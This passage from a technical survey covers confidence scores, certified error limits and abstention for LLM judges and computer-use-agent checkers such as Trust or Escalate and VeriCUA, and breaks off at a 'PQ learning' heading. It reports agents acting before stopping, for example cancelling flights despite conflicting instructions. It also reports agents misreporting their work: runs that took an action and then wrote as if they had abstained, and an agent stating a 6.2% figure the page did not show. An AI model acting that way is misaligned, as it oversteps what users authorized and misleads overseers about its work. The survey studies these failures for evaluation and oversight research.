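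Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts, eight right (R) and two wrong (W), and two scores rank the same ten verdicts. The operator wants at most 10% errors among the decided cases. (The counts ignore sampling error, since ten cases are too few to certify anything.)

| Score | Verdicts, most confident first | Most the checker can decide | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | R R R R R R R R W W | 8 | 80% |
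| B | R W R R R R W R R R | 1 | 10% |

With score B, the error rate reaches 50% at the second verdict and never falls back below 10%. A score unrelated to correctness would leave the error rate near 20% at every threshold, so the checker would have to defer everything.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) reports differences almost as large in practice. The judge, the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B, decided whether answers to factual questions were correct, and could look at web search results when unsure. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several places, with a 10% error limit, coverage was 4% when the score came from the model's token probabilities and 44% when it came from a version of the model fine-tuned to predict the judge's mistakes. Average error stayed under the limit with both scores. But on the easier TriviaQA, with a 5% limit, token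 probabilities gave 12% coverage and the fine-tuned score gave none.

These figures use thresholds found by searching on the calibration labels without a correction, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover them. With token probabilities and a 20% limit, the correction reduced coverage on HotpotQA from 74% to 30%.

### What the common scores measure

| Score | How to get it | What it measures | Borderline case it can miss |
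|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read off the probability the model gave to its verdict word | How strongly the model prefers that word after one prompt | An instruction with two readings, if the judge adopted one without considering the other |
| Stated confidence | Ask the judge for a number | What the model writes about its own certainty | Any kind, because the number often has little to do with correctness |
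| Agreement among samples | Ask several times with some randomness and count the commonest verdict | How stable the verdict is | Missing evidence, because every sample sees the same screenshot |
| Agreement among simulated annotators | Show the model a different person's labelled examples each time, and average the results | How much the verdict depends on whose standards apply | Missing evidence, and any reading that the examples don't touch on |

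None of the four scores helps much with the report that was never saved. If the screenshot shows the new figures, the judge will probably accept with high confidence, give the same verdict every time, and predict that every annotator would accept too. Catching this error requires opening the file, as the evidence-gathering checkers in the next section do.

Researchers usually compare scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores get 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested judges that pick the better of two responses. It also tested a score that asks the judge twice, with the responses in either order, and averages the two probabilities. The table combines some of its results with those of Jung and colleagues, whose method is described below.

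| Judge and data set | Token probability | Stated confidence | Simulated annotators | Average over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, AlpacaEval | 0.642 | 0.550 | 0.723 | – |
| GPT-4-turbo, TL;DR | 0.731 | 0.548 | 0.755 | – |
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval | 0.457 | 0.490 | 0.632 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MT-Bench | 0.704 | 0.450 | 0.600 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Chatbot Arena | 0.697 | 0.476 | 0.608 | 0.744 |

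In nearly every row, stated confidence separates correct from incorrect verdicts about as well as chance. It can still be better calibrated than token probability. When Llama-3.1-70B judged MT-Bench, its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 10 points on average, compared with 19 for token probability, but its AUROC was only 0.48, compared with 0.74. A judge that writes "75%" next to every verdict and is right three times out of four is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for deciding which verdicts to defer.

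Simulated annotators did better than token probability with the older judges and worse with Qwen2.5-14B. Differences in implementation may explain part of this. Jung and colleagues average probabilities, while Badshah and colleagues count five votes, which can produce only a few distinct scores. Badshah and colleagues saw the same effect in their own method, where averaging the probabilities from the two orders always ranked verdicts better than checking whether the two verdicts matched.

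A goal judgment usually has no second response to swap with the first. A similar check would be to ask the judge, in separate calls, whether the outcome satisfies the instruction and whether it fails to, then average the confidence in success implied by each answer. Nobody has shown that this works as well as swapping, but trying it takes only one extra call.

### Trust or Escalate

*Trust or Escalate*, by Jung and colleagues, gives language-model judges a guaranteed rate of agreement with people. Each judge sees a request and two responses and predicts which response most people prefer. The judges were Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, which are far weaker than current models.

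The standard scores were badly overconfident. GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human majority on 72% of the pairs in AlpacaEval, a collection of requests to chat assistants, but its confidence was off by about 22 points on average, whether it came from token probabilities or from asking. Simulated Annotators, the score they propose instead, works as follows:

1. Take five people who have labelled some pairs, and five labelled examples from each.
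2. For each person, show the model that person's examples and have it predict their verdict on the new pair.
3. Average the five sets of probabilities. The response with the higher average is the verdict, and that average is the confidence score.

This reduced GPT-4-turbo's calibration error from 22 points to 9.5 on AlpacaEval, and from 20 to 4 on TL;DR, a collection of summaries of online posts. But it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from imitating people, because a good deal of it seems to come from varying the prompt. When Jung and colleagues replaced the labels in the examples with coin tosses, AUROC on AlpacaEval still rose from 0.642 to 0.705, most of the way to the 0.723 achieved with real labels. On TL;DR, random labels produced most of the gain in calibration but almost none of the gain in ranking.

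The cascade saves money by trying the cheapest judge first. If Mistral-7B's confidence reaches its threshold, its verdict stands. Otherwise the pair goes to GPT-3.5-turbo and then, if necessary, to GPT-4-turbo. If no judge reaches its threshold, the system defers. Each threshold comes from fixed-sequence testing on the calibration cases that the earlier judges deferred, with a third of δ for each judge. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the three judges' error rates, so it stays within the limit if all three do.

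The main test used 500 calibration pairs from TL;DR, δ = 0.1 and a 90% agreement target, and was repeated over 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, deciding when its confidence is at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold set by the error count with no statistical correction | 57.7% | 47.5% |
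| Cascade with Simulated Annotators | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The cascade met the target in at least 90% of runs, as guaranteed. The uncorrected threshold gave only two points more coverage and missed the target in more than half of runs. Within the cascade, GPT-4-turbo made 43.5% of the decisions, and the two cheaper judges each made about half of the rest. On Chatbot Arena, with an 85% target, the cascade had 63.2% coverage and met the target in 91.0% of runs.

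Most operators probably don't need five simulated annotators. Using one instead of five reduced coverage on Chatbot Arena only from 63.2% to 60.9% and cut the cost of model calls by more than three quarters.

Jung and colleagues also checked whether the system deferred the pairs that people find hard. Several people labelled each pair, and on average 81.5% of them sided with the majority on deferred pairs, compared with 90.2% on decided pairs. People did disagree more on the deferred pairs, but the difference was modest, and they mostly agreed on many of those pairs.

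An operator copying the method for goal judgments faces two difficulties. The first is that a 1% error limit, which allows a tenth as many errors as a 90% agreement target, requires many more labels. With δ = 0.1 split equally among three judges, each judge would need 339 error-free decisions to certify 1%, so 500 labels could certify at most one of them. The second is that the proof treats each earlier judge's threshold as fixed during calibration of the next, although the same labels helped to choose it. The operator can avoid this second problem by listing combinations of all three thresholds in advance, from strictest to loosest, and testing the whole cascade's error rate for each combination in turn. Each test can then use all of δ.

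### Newer judges

In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) reran the cascade with open-weight judges as large as GPT-OSS-120B. They kept the 500 calibration cases and δ = 0.1, and set an 85% target. With Simulated Annotators as the score, the cascade met the target in 90.8% of runs on AlpacaEval and 90.2% on Chatbot Arena, but in only 73.6% on TL;DR and 46.9% on HH-RLHF, a collection of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. With token probability as the score, it decided 58.6% of the HH-RLHF pairs and missed the target in all 1,000 runs.

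A fixed-sequence test is valid for a risk curve of any shape, so the cause Jin and colleagues give, scores that don't rise steadily with human agreement, can't be the whole explanation. Chance variation in the test sets lowers the measured success rate somewhat, but not to zero. Either the calibration and test cases differed in some way, or the procedure departed from the one the theorem covers. An operator should therefore test the complete procedure on labelled cases before trusting the certificate it produces.

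Their own remedy is a small neural network that learns to rank right verdicts above wrong ones. It improved both coverage and success rates in this cascade. On AlpacaEval, coverage rose from 34.1% to 38.4% and the success rate from 90.8% to 94.8%, though HH-RLHF still reached only 51.6%. The network needs about 3,000 training examples per data set. Its input is the judge's answers when prompted with every non-empty subset of each annotator's examples, which takes 155 prompts per case with five examples from each of five annotators.

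None of these studies ran the method with a leading closed model, so it is unknown how much coverage the best current judges would achieve. There is some evidence about how well newer judges agree with people. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model that checked chatbot responses against a written rubric agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. Results were worse on a looser task in *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), which reports a false-positive rate of 0.43 for GPT-5.4. By the usual definition, this means that GPT-5.4 approved 43% of the items that people rejected. Adding one sentence asking for conservative judgments raised its kappa with the human majority from 0.40 to 0.48, still well below the 0.72 between experts.

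### Why a score falls short of a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot call the distance between a judge and a perfect ranking the selective classification gap. It is 3 points for the checker in the running example. The table lists the five terms of their bound on the gap and what reduces each one.

| Source of the gap | What shrinks it |
|---|---|
| The evidence leaves the label uncertain | Repeated labels, and training that tolerates noisy ones; for goal judgments, also more evidence or a clearer instruction |
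| The judge is too weak for the task | A larger model, or training on a stronger model's answers |
| The score puts verdicts in the wrong order | A score that uses more information about each case, or that combines different models |
| The curve comes from a limited sample | More labelled cases; the error shrinks as 1/√n |
| Training went wrong, or conditions changed | Better training, and methods designed for shifted data |

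As printed, the bound that Rabanser and Papernot call an error budget can fail, because its second term is zero whenever the judge says "satisfied", even when that verdict is wrong. Suppose every outcome has a 40% chance of satisfying its instruction and the judge always says "satisfied". At 40% coverage, a perfect ranking would leave no mistakes, while this judge would be right only 40% of the time. The gap is therefore 60 points, but the bound's terms add up to only 40, apart from sampling noise. The bound holds if the second term measures how much less often the judge is right than the best possible judge would be.

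Even with this repair, the terms overlap. If the evidence always settles the label in the running example, the judge's mistakes and the ranking each account for 3 points, although the whole gap is only 3. The table is therefore useful as a list of remedies to try, but the terms don't measure how many points each would gain.

Rescaling the scores separately for each kind of task can fix the ranking, which rescaling them all together doesn't do. If a judge is overconfident about deleted files but not about edited documents, lowering only its deletion scores moves deletions below edits in the combined list.

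### Training a model to rank its own answers

Stated confidence ranks badly in models that nobody trained to give it. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, trained models to improve the area under the risk-coverage curve directly. During training, the model answers 48 questions 32 times each and states a confidence every time. The method ranks all N = 1,536 answers from least to most confident, and gives the answer in position r the weight

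w = 1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1)

The model's reward is +w for a right answer and −w for a wrong one. The weight w is about 7.9 in the most confident position, 0.7 in the middle, and almost zero at the bottom. The model therefore gets more reward by reserving high confidence for answers that are likely to be right.

They compared this with a reward for correct answers only and with one that also penalizes miscalibrated confidence. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on HotPotQA, tested on questions of the same kind.

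| Training reward | Area under the curve (lower is better) | Accuracy at 10% coverage | Accuracy at 50% coverage | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.60 | 46.0% | 37.8% | 0.57 |
| Correctness | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% | 0.56 |
| Correctness and calibration | 0.51 | 53.5% | 50.4% | 0.05 |
| Ranking | 0.44 | 66.0% | 57.2% | 0.24 |

The model trained for calibration was by far the best calibrated, but it ranked its answers less well than the ranking-trained model. The ranking-trained model's average confidence was 0.89 on questions that all three trained models got right and 0.52 on questions they all got wrong. The correctness-trained model's averages were 1.00 and 0.98. The ranking-trained model also did best on six other data sets, where the area (lower is better) was 0.41 for the ranking reward, 0.46 and 0.47 for the other two rewards, and 0.44 with no extra training.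 After training on mathematics problems, the differences on similar problems were smaller, with areas of 0.24 for the ranking reward and 0.26 and 0.28 for the other two.

Luo and colleagues also tested the HotPotQA models on medical exam questions, with a target of 75% accuracy. The ranking-trained model answered only 3.0% of the test questions and got 30 of 38 right (78.9%). The calibration-trained model answered 1.4% and got 13 of 18 right (72.2%). These samples are too small to separate the two methods. With eight errors in 38 answers, the ranking-trained model's true error rate could be as high as about 35% at 95% confidence, so the test doesn't establish that it meets the 25% limit implied by the target. The operator couldn't make the rule stricter, because the threshold was already a stated confidence of 1.0.

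This kind of training needs an automatic way to tell right answers from wrong ones. For goal judgments, that would usually be a benchmark's scripts, and the model would learn the scripts' mistakes too. The models in the study were small and answered questions themselves, so the results don't show how well the method would work for a judge of finished tasks.

### Choosing a score without using up the calibration set

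If an operator tries four scores on the calibration set and keeps the best, the guarantee must hold for all four. Dividing δ = 0.05 by four raises the number of error-free cases needed for a 1% error limit from 299 to 437. The procedure below uses separate development data to choose the score, so the certificate can use all of δ.

1. Draw one random sample of finished tasks and split it at random into a development set and a calibration set. Keep tasks from the same user and day together. Nobody looks at the judge's results on the calibration set until the last step.
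2. Run the judge on the development set and save everything the scores need: the probability of each verdict, the stated confidence, and several repeated answers. Any labelled examples in the prompt must come from outside the calibration set.
3. Read the most confident mistakes before comparing scores. If the judge lacked a fact, give it access to the file. If it accepts too readily, change the prompt. Either change can help more than a new score, but run the judge again afterwards.
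4. Draw a risk-coverage curve for each score and compare coverage near the error limit. If the limit applies to false acceptances, use only the acceptances. AUROC can mislead here, because it also counts the order of cases that the checker will defer anyway.
5. Check that the difference is real. With 300 development tasks and a 6% error rate there are only 18 mistakes, and coverage at a 1% limit depends on the three or four most confident of them. Resample the tasks many times and see how often the same score wins. If there is no clear winner, take the cheapest.
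6. If two scores catch different mistakes, try combining them, for example by ranking each case by the lower of its two scores. Train any learned combination on part of the development set and compare it with the others on the rest. Badshah and colleagues instead trained their learned scores on the calibration set, using a model that had not seen the case being scored. That reduces overfitting, but the scores still depend on other calibration labels, so the exact binomial bound no longer strictly applies.
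7. Fix the model version, prompt, examples, score and list of thresholds, and write them down. Then run the fixed-sequence test once on the calibration set. If the result is disappointing and someone changes the score because of it, the new version needs fresh labels.

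## Letting checkers of finished tasks, and the agents themselves, abstain

VeriCUA, which Sun and colleagues released in October 2026, searches the machine for facts that the screen doesn't show, such as whether the agent saved the file, and abstains if it can't establish them. It works as follows:

1. Inspect the application. After the agent stops, the checker finds out which programs, folders and databases the machine has.
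2. Write a rubric. A language model turns the instruction into a list of requirements and marks each one hard (success depends on it) or soft.
3. Gather evidence. The checker picks a test for an open requirement, such as a new screenshot, a file read or a database query, and uses the result to choose the next test. It can read the machine but not change it.
4. Mark each requirement met, unmet or unknown. One confirmation from stored data is enough for "met", while "unmet" takes two separate tests that contradict the requirement. The agent's own announcement that it has finished can't make a requirement met.
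5. Accept if every hard requirement is met, reject if any is unmet, and otherwise abstain.

Sun and colleagues illustrate the method with a request to save a note. Suppose the note should say "Call Anna on Friday". The instruction doesn't say where the app keeps its notes, so a checker that wrote its rubric without inspecting the phone might guess a folder and fail the agent for leaving it empty. VeriCUA inspects the phone first and finds the app's database. Its rubric then has two hard requirements, that a new note exists and that it contains this text. The rubric treats the database only as a place to look for the note.

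The agent's log records that it typed the text, and the final screen displays it, but both could happen even if the app never stored the note. The checker therefore queries the database. If the query returns the note, the checker accepts. If the query returns nothing, the checker runs a second test, such as a search of the phone's files, before it rejects. If the checker can't open the database, the requirement stays unknown and the checker abstains.

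This procedure handles missing evidence well, but it does little about ambiguous instructions. The model drafts two rubrics and merges them into one, and its prompt calls for a strict reading of whatever the instruction names. If the drafts differ because the instruction has two readings, merging them removes that difference before the search for evidence begins. So when an agent saves the corrected report under a new name, VeriCUA will probably give a firm verdict. An operator could apply the consistent selective strategy with two readings by keeping both drafts, judging the outcome by each, and deferring when the verdicts differ.

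### What VeriCUA's results support

Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with a single-pass judge, which receives the instruction and the final screenshot and outputs a one-word answer. Both used Gemini 3 Flash. The third benchmark, ScienceBoard, consists of tasks in scientific desktop software.

| Benchmark | False-positive rate, single-pass judge | False-positive rate, VeriCUA | Share VeriCUA decided | Accuracy on decided cases |
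|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 5.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

The false-positive rates are taken over all failed outcomes and count an abstention as a "fail" verdict. Over the failed outcomes that VeriCUA decided, its false acceptance rates are higher, at about 9%, 17% and 8%. (The published AndroidWorld rates are also slightly too high. An appendix counts three false acceptances among 41 failed outcomes, which is 7.3%.)

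VeriCUA got these results mainly by accepting fewer failed outcomes, while still accepting nearly as many successful ones. On OSWorld, the single-pass judge accepted 120 successful outcomes and 56 failed ones, while VeriCUA accepted 114 successful ones and 28 failed ones. On ScienceBoard, both accepted 24 successful outcomes, but the single-pass judge accepted 32 failed ones and VeriCUA accepted 7.

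Access to stored data affected coverage the most. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA decided 45% of cases when it could use only the graphical interface. With file and database reads it decided 82%, and false acceptances stayed at three.

Sun and colleagues give no statistical bound, but their percentages are precise enough to recover the counts. The table gives exact binomial bounds at 95% confidence, calculated from those counts. These bounds hold if the episodes are independent and nobody adjusted the checker after seeing them.

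| Benchmark | Errors among decided cases | Limit on selective risk | False acceptances among acceptances | Limit on that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 3 of 61 | 12% | 3 of 32 | 22% |
| OSWorld | 32 of 282 | 15% | 28 of 142 | 26% |
| ScienceBoard | 10 of 119 | 14% | 7 of 31 | 38% |

VeriCUA was 95.1% accurate on the 61 AndroidWorld cases it decided, but a sample that small can certify only a 12% error limit, not 5%. The figures for acceptances are worse because nearly all of VeriCUA's errors on decided cases were false acceptances, including all three on AndroidWorld.

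Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of the 28 false acceptances on OSWorld to label errors by the benchmark's evaluator. This is consistent with the earlier audits, which found the evaluator's scripts too harsh. With those cases removed, about 7% of acceptances are false and the limit falls to about 12%.

Repeating the check helps if the repeats use different evidence. Sun and colleagues ran several passes on a deliberately difficult set of AndroidWorld cases. They kept a verdict when the other passes abstained, and abstained when two verdicts conflicted. Three standard passes plus one that could inspect images decided 87% of cases, with two false acceptances and two false rejections. A majority vote that counted abstentions as "fail" wrongly rejected at least 20 successes.

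A better model can replace some of the exploration when the evidence is already fixed. On the recorded runs of OSReward, VeriCUA with Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human labels 87.2% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 agreed 89.7% of the time with a single call. But a recording contains only the evidence that was saved. When VeriCUA can't settle a recorded case, it falls back on a single-pass verdict instead of abstaining. This happened on 23% of recorded runs from the web benchmark WebArena. An operator who wants VeriCUA to abstain would have to turn that fallback off.

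### How well a checker agrees with people

VeriCUA's results on live machines measure agreement with scripts. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) instead compares its Universal Verifier's judgments with people's. The verifier gives each recorded web task an outcome label and a process score. The outcome label is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, so it is a goal judgment. The process score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the agent worked given the obstacles it met. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page can earn full process credit and still fail on outcome.

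The verifier writes its rubric from the instruction alone, because a model that has seen the agent's work tends to write criteria the work will meet. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the few most relevant to each. It scores the run twice, first from the log of actions and then with the screenshots, and looks for discrepancies. In one run, this revealed that the agent had reported a 6.2% improvement after viewing a page that showed 2.8%. A separate pass looks for side effects, such as adding a product to the cart when the user only wanted to compare shipping costs.

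Two groups of people labelled runs by a small browser agent, Fara-7B.

| | Experts, 140 runs | Outside annotators, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: agreement (kappa) | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Outcome: failures accepted | 1% | 8% |
| Outcome: successes rejected | 32% | 31% |
| Process: agreement (kappa) | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Process: failures accepted | 4% | 20% |
| Process: successes rejected | 24% | 29% |

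The 8% is a share of failed outcomes, and Fara-7B succeeded on only about one in six of those runs. The published rates imply roughly 7 false acceptances and 12 correct ones, so more than a third of the accepted outcomes were failures. The 1% for the first group comes from only about 60 failed runs, and even zero false acceptances in that many runs would be consistent with a true rate of 5%.

Rosset and colleagues' data give some reason to doubt their conclusion that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. Outside annotators judged each run before seeing the verifier's verdict and again afterwards. Before they saw it, the verifier's outcome kappa with them was 0.39, lower than their agreement with each other, which was 0.57. The verifier's kappa with them rose to 0.63 after they saw its verdict.

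The annotators changed 34 outcome judgments, 31 of them from success to failure. Some changes corrected real mistakes. For example, one annotator had approved a search for the cheapest certified Porsche 911 because the agent had set the right filters, but the annotator had overlooked a cheaper car in the results. But the checker can also persuade annotators too easily, and then its errors end up in the labels. For a calibration set, it would be safer to show people the screenshots the checker relied on without its verdict.

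The Universal Verifier can't abstain, and it treats ambiguous instructions very differently from VeriCUA. Under its guidelines, a booking through OpenTable is usually acceptable when the user asked for a table through the booking site Resy, on the assumption that the user mainly wants the table. VeriCUA's prompt makes anything the instruction names an exact requirement, so the same booking should fail. Either convention may be right for a particular user. A disagreement between the two would be a good reason to ask the user, especially as the Universal Verifier rejects nearly a third of the outcomes that people consider successful.

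### Asking before an irreversible step

Judging the finished task comes too late if the agent has already sent the message or paid the bill. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, trained the successors of Fara-7B to consult the user first. They call a step at which the agent should do so a critical point, and use a language model to sort each task by three questions:

- Did the user authorize the irreversible action?
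- Did the user give all the details of the task?
- Did the user supply the personal information it requires?

Each of the eight combinations of answers has an expected behaviour. If a user asks for a particular hotel room on particular dates but gives no name and no permission to book, the agent should fill in what it knows, ask for the rest, and then ask for permission before submitting. If the user has supplied everything and told the agent to submit, it should submit without stopping to ask.

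A stronger model, GPT-5.4, performs the tasks, with another model playing the user. A run enters the training data only if it passes three checks. On live websites, the Universal Verifier's process score must be at least 0.8. An efficiency rating must be at least 4 out of 5, and the agent must not have crossed a critical point without approval. The process score suits runs that properly stop short of the goal, but it lets in more errors. In the test with outside annotators, the verifier gave passing process scores to 20% of the runs that people had marked as failures.

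Awadallah and colleagues report that the trained models stop at critical points about as often as Fara-7B did, but they give no rate. The result is useful because Fara-7B learned never to go past such a point, while the new models may continue once the user agrees. But the benchmark runs replace the user with a fixed reply, so they don't show whether the agent asks useful questions or asks too many.

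Whether an agent should ask a person before acting depends on how much harm a mistake would cause, as well as how likely it is. If a search and a bank transfer each have a 20% chance of being wrong, the agent has more reason to ask about the transfer, because a search is easy to repeat. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a controller that weights the probability of failure by the harm it would cause, then chooses among acting, checking further, trying the action in a sandbox and asking a person. With the same amount of computing, 7.0% of simulated runs had a harmful side effect, compared with 14.8% when the controller gave priority to the most uncertain actions. Ranking actions by probability times harm lowered the rate to 5.8%, but sent 45% more actions to people. Zhang and colleagues assumed how effective each intervention would be, so these numbers compare deferral rules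 within a model and don't predict results in use.

### Agents that notice too late

Agents need to proceed when a task is sound and stop when it isn't. If a benchmark tests only one of these, an agent can score well by always proceeding or always stopping. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests agents on pairs of tasks. One version of each task is sound, and the other contains a single change that should stop the agent, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two conflicting records. The agent passes a pair only if it carries out the first version and explicitly refuses or asks a question on the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random whether to act, ignoring the content, has an expected score of at most 25%.

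Across 263 pairs and 17 models, paired scores ranged from 33.0% for GPT-4o to 59.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. Gemini passed 90.5% of the sound tasks and 65.4% of the altered ones, while Opus passed 76.5% and 79.0%. On average, models passed 80.6% of the sound tasks and 59.1% of the altered ones. Paired scores were lowest when sources conflicted (28%) and highest when the agent lacked a necessary tool (67%). Models stopped correctly no more often when the task would change something (58.5%) than when it only asked for information (61.8%).

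Liu and colleagues conclude that the ability to abstain is largely independent of the ability to solve tasks. Within a model, the correlation between passing the sound version of a task and passing its altered version averaged −0.10. However, their score for sound tasks mostly measures whether the agent went ahead, not how well it did the work. A model strongly inclined to act will therefore score higher on sound tasks and lower on altered ones, which could hide a real benefit from greater ability. The results still show that a high completion rate is not evidence that an agent knows when to stop.

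The most misleading failures were 115 runs (2.6% of runs on altered tasks) in which the agent took the action and then wrote as though it had abstained. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 74% of failures where the problem emerged only during the task, the agent had already seen it in a tool's output and went ahead anyway, so better evidence alone would not have prevented those actions.

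A check outside the agent might help. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), one of two concurrent studies of the same problem that Liu and colleagues name, puts a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. Before each call, the checkpoint tests whether the required fields are present, whether it can confirm the current state, and whether the user has authorized the action. A separate model judges the authorization without seeing the agent's reasoning. The table compares this checkpoint with no safeguard and with a written instruction to pause. Each cell gives the share of 120 hazardous tasks the system blocked, then the share of 24 authorized tasks it completed.

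| Model | No safeguard | Written instruction | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 4.2% | 90.0% / 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3% / 70.8% | 77.5% / 79.2% | 90.0% / 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 29.2% | 75.8% / 8.3% | 90.0% / 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 45.8% | 81.7% / 62.5% | 90.8% / 91.7% |

With the written instruction, GPT-4o completed one of the 24 tasks that the user had explicitly authorized. The checkpoint blocked the largest share of hazardous tasks with all seven models. Six of them also completed the most authorized tasks with it, but Llama 3.1 8B completed only 75.0%, compared with 91.7% with no safeguard. Each completion rate comes from only 24 tasks, and the 144 scenarios are far from independent because a language model produced them as variations on 24 that people had written.

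The other concurrent study, by Luo, Wen and Wang, adapts three existing benchmarks so that some tasks become impossible, and measures how soon agents stop. An earlier study, *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested 12 models on quitting when they lack confidence. The newest models tested in AgentAbstain, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the leading ones, so its scores may understate what agents can do now.

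### Adding a certified threshold

Nobody has yet certified an error limit for any of these checkers, but VeriCUA looks like a good candidate. It produces no numerical confidence score, but an operator can make its rules for weighing evidence stricter or looser. The strictest rule might accept an outcome only if three passes agree and two separate tests confirm every hard requirement. The next might require two passes, and the loosest a single pass with one confirmation. VeriCUA stores its findings, so the operator can apply every rule to the same cases without inspecting the machines again. If the operator fixes the list of rules in advance, a fixed-sequence test would certify the loosest rule that passes the test.

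*Certified by Abstention* (2026) follows a similar pattern for written reasoning. It fits a verifier's score on training data, freezes it, and then sets the acceptance threshold with the binomial bound. A computer-task checker has more parts to freeze, including the model, the prompts, the number of passes and its access to the machine. If the checker could read the database during calibration but can't in use, more requirements will stay unknown and the certificate will no longer apply.

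Zhang and colleagues give two conditions that are easy to miss. First, the certificate must cover the cases the complete system decides. If people later take over some of the accepted outcomes because those are quick to inspect, the remaining outcomes may have a higher error rate than the accepted group as a whole, so the operator has to certify the remainder. Second, the operator must calibrate on only one record from each run, as Rahman and colleagues also suggest. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that an agent's early decisions change which situations it meets later, so well-calibrated confidence at each step doesn't guarantee well-calibrated confidence for the whole run. A single verdict on the finished task avoids most of this problem.

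The labels also have to come from a better source than another judge. *Conf-Gen* (2026) offers a conformal guarantee for web agents that make several attempts at a task, but a language model determines which attempts succeeded. Its benchmark is WebVoyager, and when Rosset and colleagues tested the standard GPT-4o judge for that benchmark, it accepted 45% of the failed runs in one of their sets and 60% in the other. People can label runs more accurately if they have the evidence. VeriCUA's AndroidWorld setup saves a snapshot of the phone after each task, so human labelers could open the files themselves.

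On OSWorld, VeriCUA accepted 39% of outcomes, so an operator would need about 760 finished tasks to collect 300 acceptances for people to label. If 7% of acceptances are false, as the corrected counts suggest, the operator would have only slightly better than an even chance of certifying a 10% limit on false acceptances with those labels. To meet a 1% limit, the checker would first have to improve or defer more. By Kotte's formula, even with a perfect ranking, it would have to send at least another 6% of its acceptances to people.

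## What can be guaranteed when new outcomes differ from the calibration cases

An operator may certify a checker on one month's tasks and use it the next month. If the tasks, the agent or the software changes in between, the checker can fail by deferring far more often while staying accurate, or by deciding as many cases as before with an error rate above the certified limit. The deferral rule largely determines which failure occurs.

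### One interval, two failures

Suppose a user asks an agent for a summary "of a few pages" and will accept any length within some unstated interval. The user has accepted lengths from 2 to 5 pages, and the nearest rejected lengths are 1 and 6 pages. Every interval that fits these labels starts between 1 and 2 pages and ends between 5 and 6. The agent has hardly ever produced a length inside either gap, so even a thousand labels have not narrowed them.

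One checker follows the consistent selective strategy and answers only where all these readings agree. A second sets its limits at the midpoints, 1.5 and 5.5 pages, uses the distance to the nearer limit as its confidence score, and defers within 0.1 page of a limit. Neither makes a mistake on 1,000 fresh calibration cases that avoid the gaps, and the second checker is certified to have an error rate below 0.3% at 95% confidence.

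A new version of the agent then writes longer summaries, with lengths spread evenly between 5 and 6 pages. Suppose the user's true upper limit is 5.1 pages.

| Deferral rule | Coverage before | Coverage after | Selective risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All readings agree | nearly 100% | 0% | no verdicts, so no errors |
| Fixed confidence threshold | nearly 100% | 80% | 37.5% |

The second checker accepts lengths up to 5.4 pages and rejects those above 5.6, so it wrongly accepts everything between 5.1 and 5.4. A stricter threshold would have prevented this, but the calibration cases gave the operator no reason to choose one. If its score dropped on unfamiliar outcomes, the checker would have deferred more instead, but the certificate does not ensure that the score drops.

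### A change in the outcomes, or in the goal

In this example the outcomes changed but the user's wishes didn't, which learning theorists call covariate shift. The goal can change too. If the user's manager now wants at most 4 pages, the old labels for summaries between 4 and 5 pages are wrong. Both checkers will accept a 4.5-page summary without abstaining, and the new outcomes may look exactly like the old ones.

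Most of the theory covers only changes in the outcomes. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), whose *Beyond Perturbations* underlies most of this section, assume that the true rule stays the same. They give the example of detecting illegal images, which the law defines by the image alone, and note that the rule could change if the law did.

A limited guarantee still holds when the goal changes. Suppose the correct verdict differs between the old and new goals for a share κ of the new outcomes. The checker's generalized risk (the share of all cases it decides wrongly) then rises by at most κ, because any verdict that is wrong under the new goal was either already wrong under the old one or is about an outcome on which the goals differ. For example, if the goals differ only on summaries between 4 and 5 pages long, and these make up 15% of new summaries, a 1% limit on the risk becomes 16%.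 The operator can't estimate κ from unlabelled outcomes and has to ask the user again.

### PQ learning

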